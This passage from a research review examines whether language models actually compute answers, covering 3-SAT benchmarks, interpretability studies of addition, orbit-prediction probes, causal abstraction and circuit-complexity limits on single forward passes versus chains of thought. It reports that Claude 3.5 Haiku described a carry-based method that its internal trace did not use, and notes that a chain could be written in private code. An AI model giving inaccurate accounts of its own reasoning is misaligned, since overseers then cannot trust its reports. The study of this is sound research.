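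The result also limits Patel's conclusion that memorisation and verification can be taught by example but search cannot. Here a network learned search by imitation, though in a tidier format and on a simpler puzzle. Its accuracy fell steeply on formulas with more variables than any in the training data, so these networks solved at most a size-limited version of 3-SAT.

### Assignments that a program can check

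The most direct evidence that a commercial model has solved a formula is a correct assignment. A formula with 50 variables and 4.26 clauses per variable has 213 clauses, and a random assignment has about a one in two trillion chance of satisfying them all. Surface clues about whether a formula is satisfiable will not produce such an assignment. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* applies this standard to 25 problems, including 3-SAT. A program generates instances guaranteed to have a solution, and a model gets credit only if the program accepts its proposed solution, so answering just "satisfiable" gets none.

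The strongest models in that benchmark were DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Even their success rates fell below 10% as the instances became harder. They wrote more tokens as difficulty rose, up to a point, and then fewer. It is unclear how well current models do. These four date from early 2025 or before, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the matched-pair study, is more than a year old. A short search found no 2026 study that checks assignments from the newest frontier models on large formulas.

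Low scores on large instances do not by themselves support any of the four readings. The transformer that Pan and colleagues built by hand is a sound solver, but it would also fail on formulas beyond its size limit. A model that makes one slip in every thousand steps would complete a thousand-step search without error only 37% of the time. A model that follows the density rule would also do badly if the large formulas lie near the threshold. The accuracy figures could look the same in all three cases. Small formulas are more informative, because errors on them are harder to explain by a lack of working time. The smallest pigeonhole formula that Llama 3.3 misjudged after renaming had only 12 variables.

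## Addition and planetary orbits: correct answers by another procedure

When a model gives a wrong verdict on a long formula, it may have used a shortcut or run out of working time. Small sums avoid this difficulty, because a model can answer them in a single forward pass and usually gets them right. The question is then whether a model that gives the right sum has added the numbers. Several groups have looked inside networks to find out, and the procedures they describe have little in common with the column method taught in schools. That difference alone doesn't count against the models, just as it didn't count against the two people who worked out 47 + 99 differently.

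### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most have many unrelated functions, so the Anthropic researchers trained a replacement network that imitates the original with 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers could then trace which features activated which others to produce an answer.

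For 36 + 59, two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activated a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path determined the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 led to one that responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, which favoured answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Together, the paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

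Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so this procedure gives the right answer whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Here it was 3 away. If the estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by ten. Neither path carries a one. Forgetting the carry would normally give 85, but the estimate prevents that error because 92 is closer to 95 than to 85.

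When the researchers asked Haiku how it found the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the trace of its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method.

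The researchers also tested a prediction based on the trace. The feature for endings 6 and 9 was active in texts with no plus sign, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the year of that volume, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. However, the replacement network copies the original imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

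### Rules of thumb and dials

Two other studies of smaller, openly available models reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, mainly using activation patching. An activation is a number that part of a network computes for a given input. The researchers ran a model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, replaced the activations of one component with those from another problem, and measured how much the scores of the two answers changed. The components with the largest effects form a circuit. In Llama3-8B, the circuit alone produced 96% of the full model's score for the correct answer, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

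Within the later layers of this circuit, about 200 neurons per layer (some 1.5%) were enough. Many follow simple patterns. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the correct answer's score only a little, but together they usually raise it above all the others. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

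The 96% figure shows that the researchers found the right components, but not that the rules of thumb explain what those components do. Two other results are evidence that they do. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. The researchers also switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, and accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it fell on other problems. The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer rules to apply to the problems that the model got wrong, but slightly more did. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was somewhat smaller on those problems. This describes the failures but doesn't predict which problems the model will get wrong.

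Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its position on several circles, which work like dials. Adding 36 and 59 on a dial with ten steps turns the hand 6 steps and then 9 more, one and a half times around, to 5. On a dial with a hundred steps, the hand ends at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape formed by the line and circles a helix, and they call the addition procedure the Clock algorithm.

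Adding distances along the line would be simpler than using dials, but a slight error of position on the line changes the answer, while a dial with only ten steps tolerates it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried the simpler method with GPT-J's own number representations. A straight line fitted them very closely, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, where GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

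To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in activations for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Replacing the real activations with a helix described by nine terms raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a general-purpose compression of the same size raised it by 6.13. The researchers then wrote similar formulas for the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons, and the model reached roughly 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs.

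Some of the account is still conjecture. The researchers could not isolate the step that turns two dial positions into one. They suspect that it uses an identity from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos(a) × cos(b) − sin(a) × sin(b)

The evidence was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which may combine the dials with other methods.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A neuron that follows the ten-step dial responds most to sums with particular last digits, and Nikankin and colleagues would probably classify it as a rule of thumb. The studies still differ on whether one organised calculation coordinates these neurons. Nikankin and colleagues regard dial-like features as only part of a larger mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several that a model uses.

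On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama3.1-8B was right 98.0% of the time, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The function GPT-J computes is therefore not addition, even for numbers below 100, whichever account of its mechanism is correct.

GPT-J's mistakes are evidence about its mechanism. More than 70% of its wrong numbers were ten too low or too high. The model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the correct one also score highly. A procedure that reliably gets the last digit right but not the size, like the one in Haiku's trace, would make the same kind of mistake. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected missed carries, but answers that were ten too low would then have been especially common when the last digits added up to ten or more, and the paper found no such pattern.

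### Where a shortcut and addition part

To find out whether an unusual procedure is addition, a tester needs sums on which the suspected shortcut would fail, such as sums of long numbers. If a model added five-digit numbers using only Haiku's two paths, the estimate would have to supply every digit except the last, so it would have to be within 5 of a total that might be near 100,000. A model that gets such sums right must be doing more than the trace of 36 + 59 shows.

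Carries are another source. In the column method we work from right to left, but a model that answers directly writes the leftmost digits first. It has to know whether a carry will arrive before it has written the digits that produce it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, report that the models they tested look only one digit ahead. A simple version of this rule adds the current column, checks the next one to the right, and carries a one if that column adds up to ten or more:

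| Sum | Column totals | Answer by the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 231 | 3, 7, 8 | 378 | 378 |
| 147 + 285 | 3, 12, 12 | 432 | 432 |
| 147 + 255 | 3, 9, 12 | 302 | 402 |

In the last row, the middle column adds up to 9, and a carry from the column to its right makes it 10. The rule doesn't use that column, so it gives 3 where the correct digit is 4.

Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a one-digit lookahead is usually enough for adding two numbers. With three numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 2, so column totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 all leave the outgoing carry undecided, and one of these comes up two times in ten. Consistent with this, Baeumel and colleagues found that the one-digit rule set an upper limit on the models' accuracy, worked fairly well for two numbers and broke down with more. The models failed exactly where a carry depends on digits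 to the right of the one the rule checks.

Because the rule correctly predicts which sums those models will get wrong, this finding supports the different-inputs reading for them. The trace of 36 + 59 predicts no wrong answers as long as the estimate stays within 5, so it supports only the claim that the procedure is different.

Random test sums would rarely reveal such a shortcut on long carries. In 47,386 + 52,614 = 100,000, a carry starts in the last column and runs through all the others. That happens in only about one in 22,000 random pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model could fail on every such pair and still score above 99.99%. Reducing the second number by one gives 47,386 + 52,613 = 99,999, in which no column carries. As with the matched formulas, a model has to get both right to show that its answer depends on the digit that changed.

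The *Rune article companion*, an informal set of notes on a personal website, describes a similar test with counting. A Llama model received four consecutive large numbers and had to write the next one. The model writes long numbers in chunks of three digits, and its failures occurred at carry boundaries. This doesn't apply to a model that first writes out the columns from right to left, because it can then carry in the usual order.

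### A network that predicts orbits

The rules of addition are fully known, so testers can always check a sum. In science, people sometimes hope that learning to predict data accurately will also lead a network to the laws behind the data. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the geometry of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would also get from predicting orbits to the law of gravity.

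They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into tokens and trained a transformer to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, a step known as fine-tuning, to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

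m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. The researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, and the network filled in the rest poorly. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to match the network's output. For five samples, the program found five different formulas, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from its output all five times.

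These odd formulas are probably not laws that the network follows. A program that has to fit a formula to scattered predictions will always find one, and will tend to find a different one in each sample. But the control shows that the method can detect Newton's law, and that the network's predictions did not obey it.

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also built a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favor one way of extrapolating when the data allow several. In a small example from the same study, a marker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move right, move left or stay. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" are different inputs with the same state, because both end at position 2.

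The tester first labels each position 0 or 1 at random. The tester then takes a network that has already learned to predict moves, trains it further on 100 labelled sequences, and records the labels it predicts for new sequences. This is repeated 100 times with fresh labels, each time starting from a new copy of the original network. If the network keeps track of position, two sequences that end at the same position should get the same label in every round, and sequences that end at different positions should often get different ones. Accuracy would be the wrong measure because the labels are random, so the network cannot infer the label of a position that never appeared in the examples.

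The transformer always predicted a legal next move on the five-position line. But it scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For orbits, the researchers used simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities in place of labels, and compared the network with a predictor that was given those quantities directly. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

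In the board game Othello, different boards can allow the same set of next moves. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on game records and found that the networks confused two boards more often when both allowed the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board still matched the real ones. As McCoy and colleagues would predict, the training task shaped what the networks learned, which was mainly the information needed to predict moves.

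The orbit network was trained to predict positions, and it did so extremely well. Its poor force predictions show that it could not easily transfer that ability to a second problem, and they undermine the assumption that a good predictor must have found the underlying law. They do not show that the network failed at the problem it was set.

The data may also have contributed to the failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, and the main simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so the training sequences contained almost no information about planetary masses. No method could have recovered the force from positions alone. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces along each orbit in the test on our own solar system so that the masses dropped out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose masses can be inferred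 from their motion, and gave it the force at two points in each sequence. The results were still poor, so the missing masses cannot explain the whole failure.

A more serious objection is that a transformer with no earlier training outscored a trained one on the Othello probe. It scored 0.71 for treating equal boards alike and 0.84 for telling different boards apart, while the trained one scored 0.70 and 0.62. Yet the trained transformer was far better at learning a new task that depends on the board, judging which player had more tiles with 96% accuracy, against 75% for the untrained one. Higher probe scores did go with better learning of new tasks among trained networks of different designs, but a low score evidently doesn't mean that training taught a network nothing useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues also acknowledge that the tester must propose a set of states before using the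 probe.

In a smaller experiment, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions in five solar systems and 10 of the 450 force values in each. Most of their estimates of the remaining values were poor. The prompt did not label the values as forces, so the experiment tested whether the models would recognise the law in the numbers and apply it, not whether they could state it.

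### Matching a network to an algorithm

All of these studies infer something about a network's procedure from experiments on the network. Causal abstraction is an attempt to state exactly when such an inference holds. It requires that the variables of a proposed algorithm correspond to activations in the network, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

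Suppose the proposed algorithm is the column method, which has a variable for the carry. The carry is 1 for 36 + 59 and 0 for 31 + 52. If we run the algorithm on 36 + 59 but use the carry from 31 + 52, the tens column gives 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 and the answer becomes 85. To test the network, we copy the activations that supposedly hold the carry from its run on 31 + 52 into its run on 36 + 59, and check whether it also answers 85. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. Researchers usually take a score of 100% for every variable to mean that the network implements the algorithm.

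Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one algorithm can pass, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

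The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect swap scores, including at least one for each algorithm. They also searched for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and found 85, which had an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each. The algorithm inside this network was therefore not identifiable in the statistical sense, because the data could not single out one algorithm.

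The evidence is mixed on whether the problem disappears in richer cases than XOR, which has only four possible inputs to test. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four operations, but widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Méloux and colleagues accept that results for toy networks may not carry over to language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

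Another difficulty lies in how testers find the matching activations. A variable such as the carry may be spread over many neurons, so the tester needs a map that translates activations into variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently powerful map can then identify the input from the activations and run the algorithm itself.

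They confirmed this with language models whose parameters were still random. The task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", where the right continuation is "Ann". A network with random parameters can't do this task, but the swap score still reached 100% with a flexible map.

The result does not hold for linear maps, which can only combine activations by weighted sums. Most researchers use only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes do not. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on addition as part of that evidence. Allowing more complicated maps may reveal real structure that simple maps miss, but it may also lead a tester to find structure that isn't there.

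Controls help with this dilemma. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix again after shuffling the order of the numbers, and the shuffled version had no effect on the model's answers. Their map was therefore not so flexible that it could fit anything. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests that the simplicity of a successful map is evidence about the network. Neither result rules out a second algorithm that fits equally well.

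Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. It may be enough that it lets us predict and change what a network does. By this standard, Lindsey and colleagues established something definite when they swapped one feature and turned 1995 into 1998, even if other descriptions of the same circuit are possible. The error analysis of GPT-J likewise showed that missed carries don't explain its answers that were ten too low, though it didn't establish exactly how GPT-J adds.

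Non-identifiability limits claims that a network runs one particular algorithm and no other. It matters less for which problem a network solves, because that depends on outputs. The XOR network gives the right answer for all four inputs, so it computes XOR under all 159 matches.

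## Multiplying permutations: what one pass can compute and what written steps add

Experiments on a trained network may not settle which of several algorithms it uses. Complexity theory can add a proof that no network of a certain shape computes a given function, however it is trained. The best-studied example is multiplying permutations, as in tracking the ball in a shell game.

Put a ball under the first of three cups and make four swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The ball moves from 1 to 2, to 3, to 1 and finally to 2. Following it takes one step per swap, but we can also get the answer without following it. If we count in threes, so that 0 means 3 and 4 means 1, then swapping positions i and j moves whatever is at position x to position i + j − x. The four swaps have the sums 3, 5, 4 and 3, so the ball ends at

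1 − 3 + 5 − 4 + 3 = 2

The result depends only on two totals, one for the odd-numbered swaps and one for the even-numbered ones. Several people could add up parts of the list at the same time without knowing where the ball was halfway through.

Nobody knows a formula like this for five cups. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, or permutations. Half of them are even, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them, and these 60 form a group called A5. In the A5 task, the input is a list of elements g1, g2, ..., gn, and the correct output is their product, the rearrangement that results from applying them all in order. A random guess is right one time in 60. An ordinary computer can solve the task easily by keeping a running product, p(i) = p(i−1)·g(i), and looking up each new value in a 60-by-60 table. But this method takes n steps in a row, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

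### The limits of one forward pass

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through, one after another, on its way to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count.

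William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that everything a transformer computes in one forward pass lies in TC0 if it stores each number in roughly log n bits, where n is the input length. A circuit can reproduce each layer in a fixed number of steps, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The circuit uses majority gates to compute averages over all n positions, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). If the number of bits doesn't grow with n, the network falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates and cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* attributes the limit to transformers processing all tokens at once, a design that makes training on a massive scale practical. Any equally parallel architecture would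 probably have a similar limit.

A circuit can multiply a list of A5 elements if its depth may grow slowly with the length of the list. It multiplies neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on, so a thousand elements take ten rounds. The grouping doesn't change the product, since (g1·g2)·(g3·g4) equals g1·g2·g3·g4. Circuits with logarithmic depth and at most two inputs per gate define the class NC1, which contains TC0. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the A5 task is as hard as any problem in NC1. A TC0 circuit for it would therefore yield TC0 circuits for every problem in NC1, making the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, which would put the A5 task outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

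Shuffles of three cups are easier to track because their group breaks down into two counters. One records whether the number of swaps so far is odd, and the other adds position numbers modulo 3, with signs that depend on the first. Groups that break down in this way are called solvable, and A5 is not one of them. Constant-depth circuits can multiply in any solvable group. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes the matching construction for networks, in which one block of layers handles each component and passes its running products to the next block.

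The bound applies to a fixed network as the lists grow longer, so it does not rule out an eight-layer network that multiplies a hundred elements correctly.

### Checking a transcript in one pass

Suppose that someone has already done the multiplication and written down every running product. Five objects start in the order ABCDE, and each move shifts three of them in a circle:

| Step | Move | Arrangement afterwards |
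|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | CABDE |
| 2 | position 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 3 | CAEBD |
| 3 | position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | ECABD |
| 4 | position 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 2 | EBCAD |

To check step 3, we need only the arrangement before it, the move and the arrangement after it. The same is true of every step, so n people could check n steps at the same time and report whether anyone had found an error. A circuit can do this with n copies of a small lookup table and one AND gate, and its depth is the same for any n. If all the checks pass, p(1) is correct, therefore p(2) is correct, and so on to the end. If the writer had turned the circle the wrong way in step 2 and made no other mistake, the transcript would end in DECAB and only the second check would fail.

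A constant-depth circuit can therefore verify the whole transcript, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such circuit can compute the final product from the list alone. This is the most precise sense in which a single forward pass suits checking better than finding. An ordinary computer can do both tasks in about n steps, so the gap here, unlike the one between P and NP, depends on how many of the steps can happen at the same time.

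The advantage disappears without the transcript. If a shallow circuit could confirm a bare claim such as "the product is EBCAD", we could also find the product with a shallow circuit, by running 60 copies, one for each possible product, and keeping the answer that passed. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to process reward models, which grade the steps of a written solution. A grader that works in one pass can check a step if a shallow computation is enough to derive it from earlier steps. It can't check a step that skips a long stretch of serial work, because it would have to redo that work. The transcript of running products has no such gaps, so it works as a certificate for its last line, though an ordinary chain of thought may not.

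These results describe what a network could compute with suitable parameters. They don't show that training produces those parameters or that any existing model checks transcripts this way. Patel's puzzle model misjudged its own correct arithmetic even though the check only required comparing two digits, which is well within the capacity of a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta end their survey by calling the link between such formal results and trained models a central challenge for the field.

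### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought adds depth because each pass can build on the result of the previous one. The amount of depth added depends on how the chain's length grows with the input.

A chain of logarithmic length, about ten tokens for an input of a thousand, adds very little. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that models with such chains stay within TC0, and the reason is closely related to the transcript check. If each token has two possible values, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains. A circuit can test all of them at once, checking whether the model would have written each token given the input and the tokens before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*,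 found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic chain would help.

A chain of linear length is enough for the A5 task, because the model can write one running product for each element. Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally that a transformer with a linear chain can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input. Such a transformer still cannot do tasks that need much more than quadratic time.

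With chains of polynomial length, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, each written token stands for one step of an ordinary computer, and the network searches the earlier text for what the computer last stored at the location it is now reading. Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of normalising activations, and they note that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical. Their result also means that no transformer with chains of polynomial length decides satisfiability for all formulas unless P equals NP. This is consistent with the hand-built solver of Pan and colleagues, which may need exponentially long text.

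Writing out a chain of steps gives a network more passes, but also more information to learn from. To separate these two effects, Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on permutations of five objects in two ways. Some networks learned to write the running products and read them back. Others received the same products only as training targets, one for each position in the input, and had to predict them in a single pass. Only the networks that wrote the products solved the task well. The others were mostly around 20% accurate, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

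### Procedures that training finds

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in almost the opposite of its usual sense, to mean a network that tracks a changing state correctly on every input of a given length but has far fewer layers than there are steps. The alternating sum for three cups and multiplying in pairs are both shortcuts in this sense. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers with logarithmic depth can track any system with a fixed number of states, and that constant depth is enough for solvable systems. For the rest, including A5, constant depth is not enough unless TC0 equals NC1.

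They also trained shallow transformers on a wide variety of such systems and usually got accurate solutions, but these worked poorly on sequences of unfamiliar lengths and on inputs from a different distribution. The theorems show that an exact shallow procedure exists, whereas the trained networks were accurate mainly on inputs like their training data, so their solutions were also shortcuts in the more usual sense. When Liu and colleagues instead trained networks to write out each intermediate state and to attend mostly to recent tokens, the networks learned to work step by step.

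Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tried to identify the procedure such networks use. They listed candidate procedures and predicted the results of two kinds of measurement for each. The first used a probe, a small classifier trained to read the current arrangement from one layer's activations. If a network handled one move per layer, the arrangement would become readable at one more position with each layer. If it multiplied neighbouring groups of moves, which they call the associative algorithm, each layer would double the number of moves combined, so on a list of 16 moves the arrangement would be readable at 2, 4, 8 and then all 16 positions.

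For the second measurement, activation patching, the researchers ran the network on a list with a different first move and restored the original activations for the first part of the list at one layer. They then measured how closely the output returned to the original answer. In a network that uses the associative algorithm, the effect of the first move spreads quickly to later positions, so the number of positions they have to restore roughly doubles with each layer.

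The networks consistently learned either this algorithm or a variant, the parity-associative algorithm. The variant first works out whether the final arrangement is odd or even, which takes only a few layers and rules out half the possibilities. It then computes the rest by combining neighbouring groups. In networks that use the variant, a probe for parity succeeds in an early layer, long before a probe for the full arrangement does. The results of patching also depend on whether the altered move changes the parity. If it does, the researchers have to restore the whole list in the later layers, because the network has already stored the wrong parity at every position. They found no sign of a step-by-step procedure, or of a fully parallel one even where the network had the capacity for it.

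A network could learn either algorithm, and which one it learned varied by chance from run to run, though the researchers could influence this by first training it on a related task. According to MIT's news article on the study (2025), networks learned the associative algorithm faster, and it worked better on longer lists. Li attributes the parity-associative algorithm's weakness to heuristics picked up early in training. The associative algorithm solves the same problem by a different procedure, at least on lists short enough for the network's layers. The parity-associative networks fit the different-inputs reading better, because the method they learned for everything except parity was fragile and failed more often on long lists. All these networks were small and trained only on this task, so the findings may not apply to how a commercial model follows a story or a computer program.

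### The ceiling of a task

Membership in TC0 is about solving every input. A user may care more about how often a model is right, and He and colleagues therefore define the ceiling of a task, the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For a given input distribution, with y(x) as the correct answer to input x, the ceiling at length n is

ceiling(d, s) = maximum of P[C(x) = y(x)]

over all circuits C with depth at most d and at most n^s gates. The limits d and s have to be fixed before n grows. For any single length, a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table, and the ceiling would always be 1.

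The definition separates three degrees of difficulty. A task is inherently serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least one input at large lengths. This is a worst-case property, so failures may be rare enough that the ceiling on accuracy is still close to 1. A task is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by a fixed amount, and maximally serial if the ceiling is no higher than the accuracy of guessing.

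The same group can have different degrees under different distributions. Suppose that in nearly all lists, at most three elements move any objects. A shallow circuit can find those elements by counting and look up their product, so the ceiling is almost 1 even for A5. A model could solve this distributional problem almost perfectly without solving the intended one.

When the elements are random, no such trick exists, provided the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 holds at every large length. The proof hides any given list inside a random one. Choose random elements h0, h1, ..., hn of A5 and replace each g(i) by

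h(i−1)⁻¹ · g(i) · h(i)

where h⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes h. In the product of the new list, each h between the two ends meets its inverse and cancels, which leaves h0⁻¹·(g1·g2·...·gn)·hn. Anyone who knows h0 and hn can recover the original product from this. Yet the new list is completely random, whatever the original was. A circuit that was right on nearly all random lists could therefore solve every list. He and colleagues, who build on a 2013 theorem by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, extend the argument to circuits that beat guessing only slightly, by running them on many disguised copies at once and comparing the pattern of answers.

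This result rules out the different-inputs reading for single-pass solutions to long random A5 lists. A shallow procedure that fails on some of these lists does no better than chance on typical ones, whereas the density rule for formulas and the one-digit lookahead for sums beat chance on typical inputs despite failing on others.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

He and colleagues prove three theorems about any transformer that writes a chain before answering. All three rest on the observation that a shallow circuit can reproduce any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times, so such a procedure's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

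The Necessity theorem is about replacing the finished chain with something that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or a repetition of the question. The answer then comes from only one useful pass, so

accuracy with the chain erased ≤ ceiling

On a maximally serial task, accuracy must fall to chance. Training cannot prevent this, because the bound holds for every setting of the parameters.

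The Depth theorem asks whether a shallow process could have written the chain. Let η be the average distance between the chains it would write and those the model actually writes, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of chains. If η is 0, the two are indistinguishable. If it is 1, they never overlap. The theorem is

accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

A model that is right 90% of the time on random A5 lists must therefore write chains that are at least about 0.88 away from anything a shallow process could produce. The same bound applies to models that generate a draft in a fixed number of rounds, as some diffusion language models do, and to models that pass a fixed number of hidden vectors forward instead of words. Filler tokens don't help either, because they make the computation wider but not deeper.

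The Locality theorem is about the final answer. A model produces it in one pass after the chain ends, so its accuracy is at most the accuracy of the best shallow decoder, a circuit that reads the question and the chain:

accuracy ≤ best shallow decoding of question and chain

Any long serial computation must therefore already have happened by the time the chain ends.

None of the theorems requires the chain to be faithful or readable. A model could write its running products in a private code, or surround them with irrelevant prose, and all three bounds would still hold. The theorems don't depend on the conjecture about TC0 and NC1, but the ceiling of 1/60 for A5 does.

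### Testing the ceiling on groups

To compare these predictions with trained networks, He and colleagues trained small transformers on four groups. In addition to A5 and the group of all 120 permutations, S5, they used two solvable groups with 60 elements each. One is addition on a clock with 60 steps. The other, A4 × Z5, combines the even permutations of four objects with a clock of five steps. The table gives the ceiling of each task and approximate accuracy on lists of 128 elements:

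| Group | Random guess | Ceiling | Trained without a chain | Trained with a chain, then erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with 60 steps | 1/60 | 1 | 1 | 1/60 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/60 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/120 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

For S5, a circuit can count the odd permutations to determine whether the product is odd or even. This halves the number of possible products, which doubles the accuracy of a guess.

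On A5, networks that wrote the running products were right at every length up to 128. Replacing the products with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing. On lists of 32 permutations, networks trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer, scored between 71% and 80% with their chains and no better than chance without them.

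The other rows show how far a trained network can fall short of its capacity. A shallow circuit can multiply perfectly in A4 × Z5, but the networks without a chain learned only the part of the product that counting determines and guessed among the four remaining candidates. These networks were given the correct running product at every position during training. When trained on only the final answer, they learned nothing, even for clock addition on lists of eight.

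The last column also shows that a drop in accuracy after erasure doesn't prove the task requires a chain, only that the network used one. Clock addition doesn't need a chain, yet when a network was trained to write one, erasing it reduced accuracy to chance.

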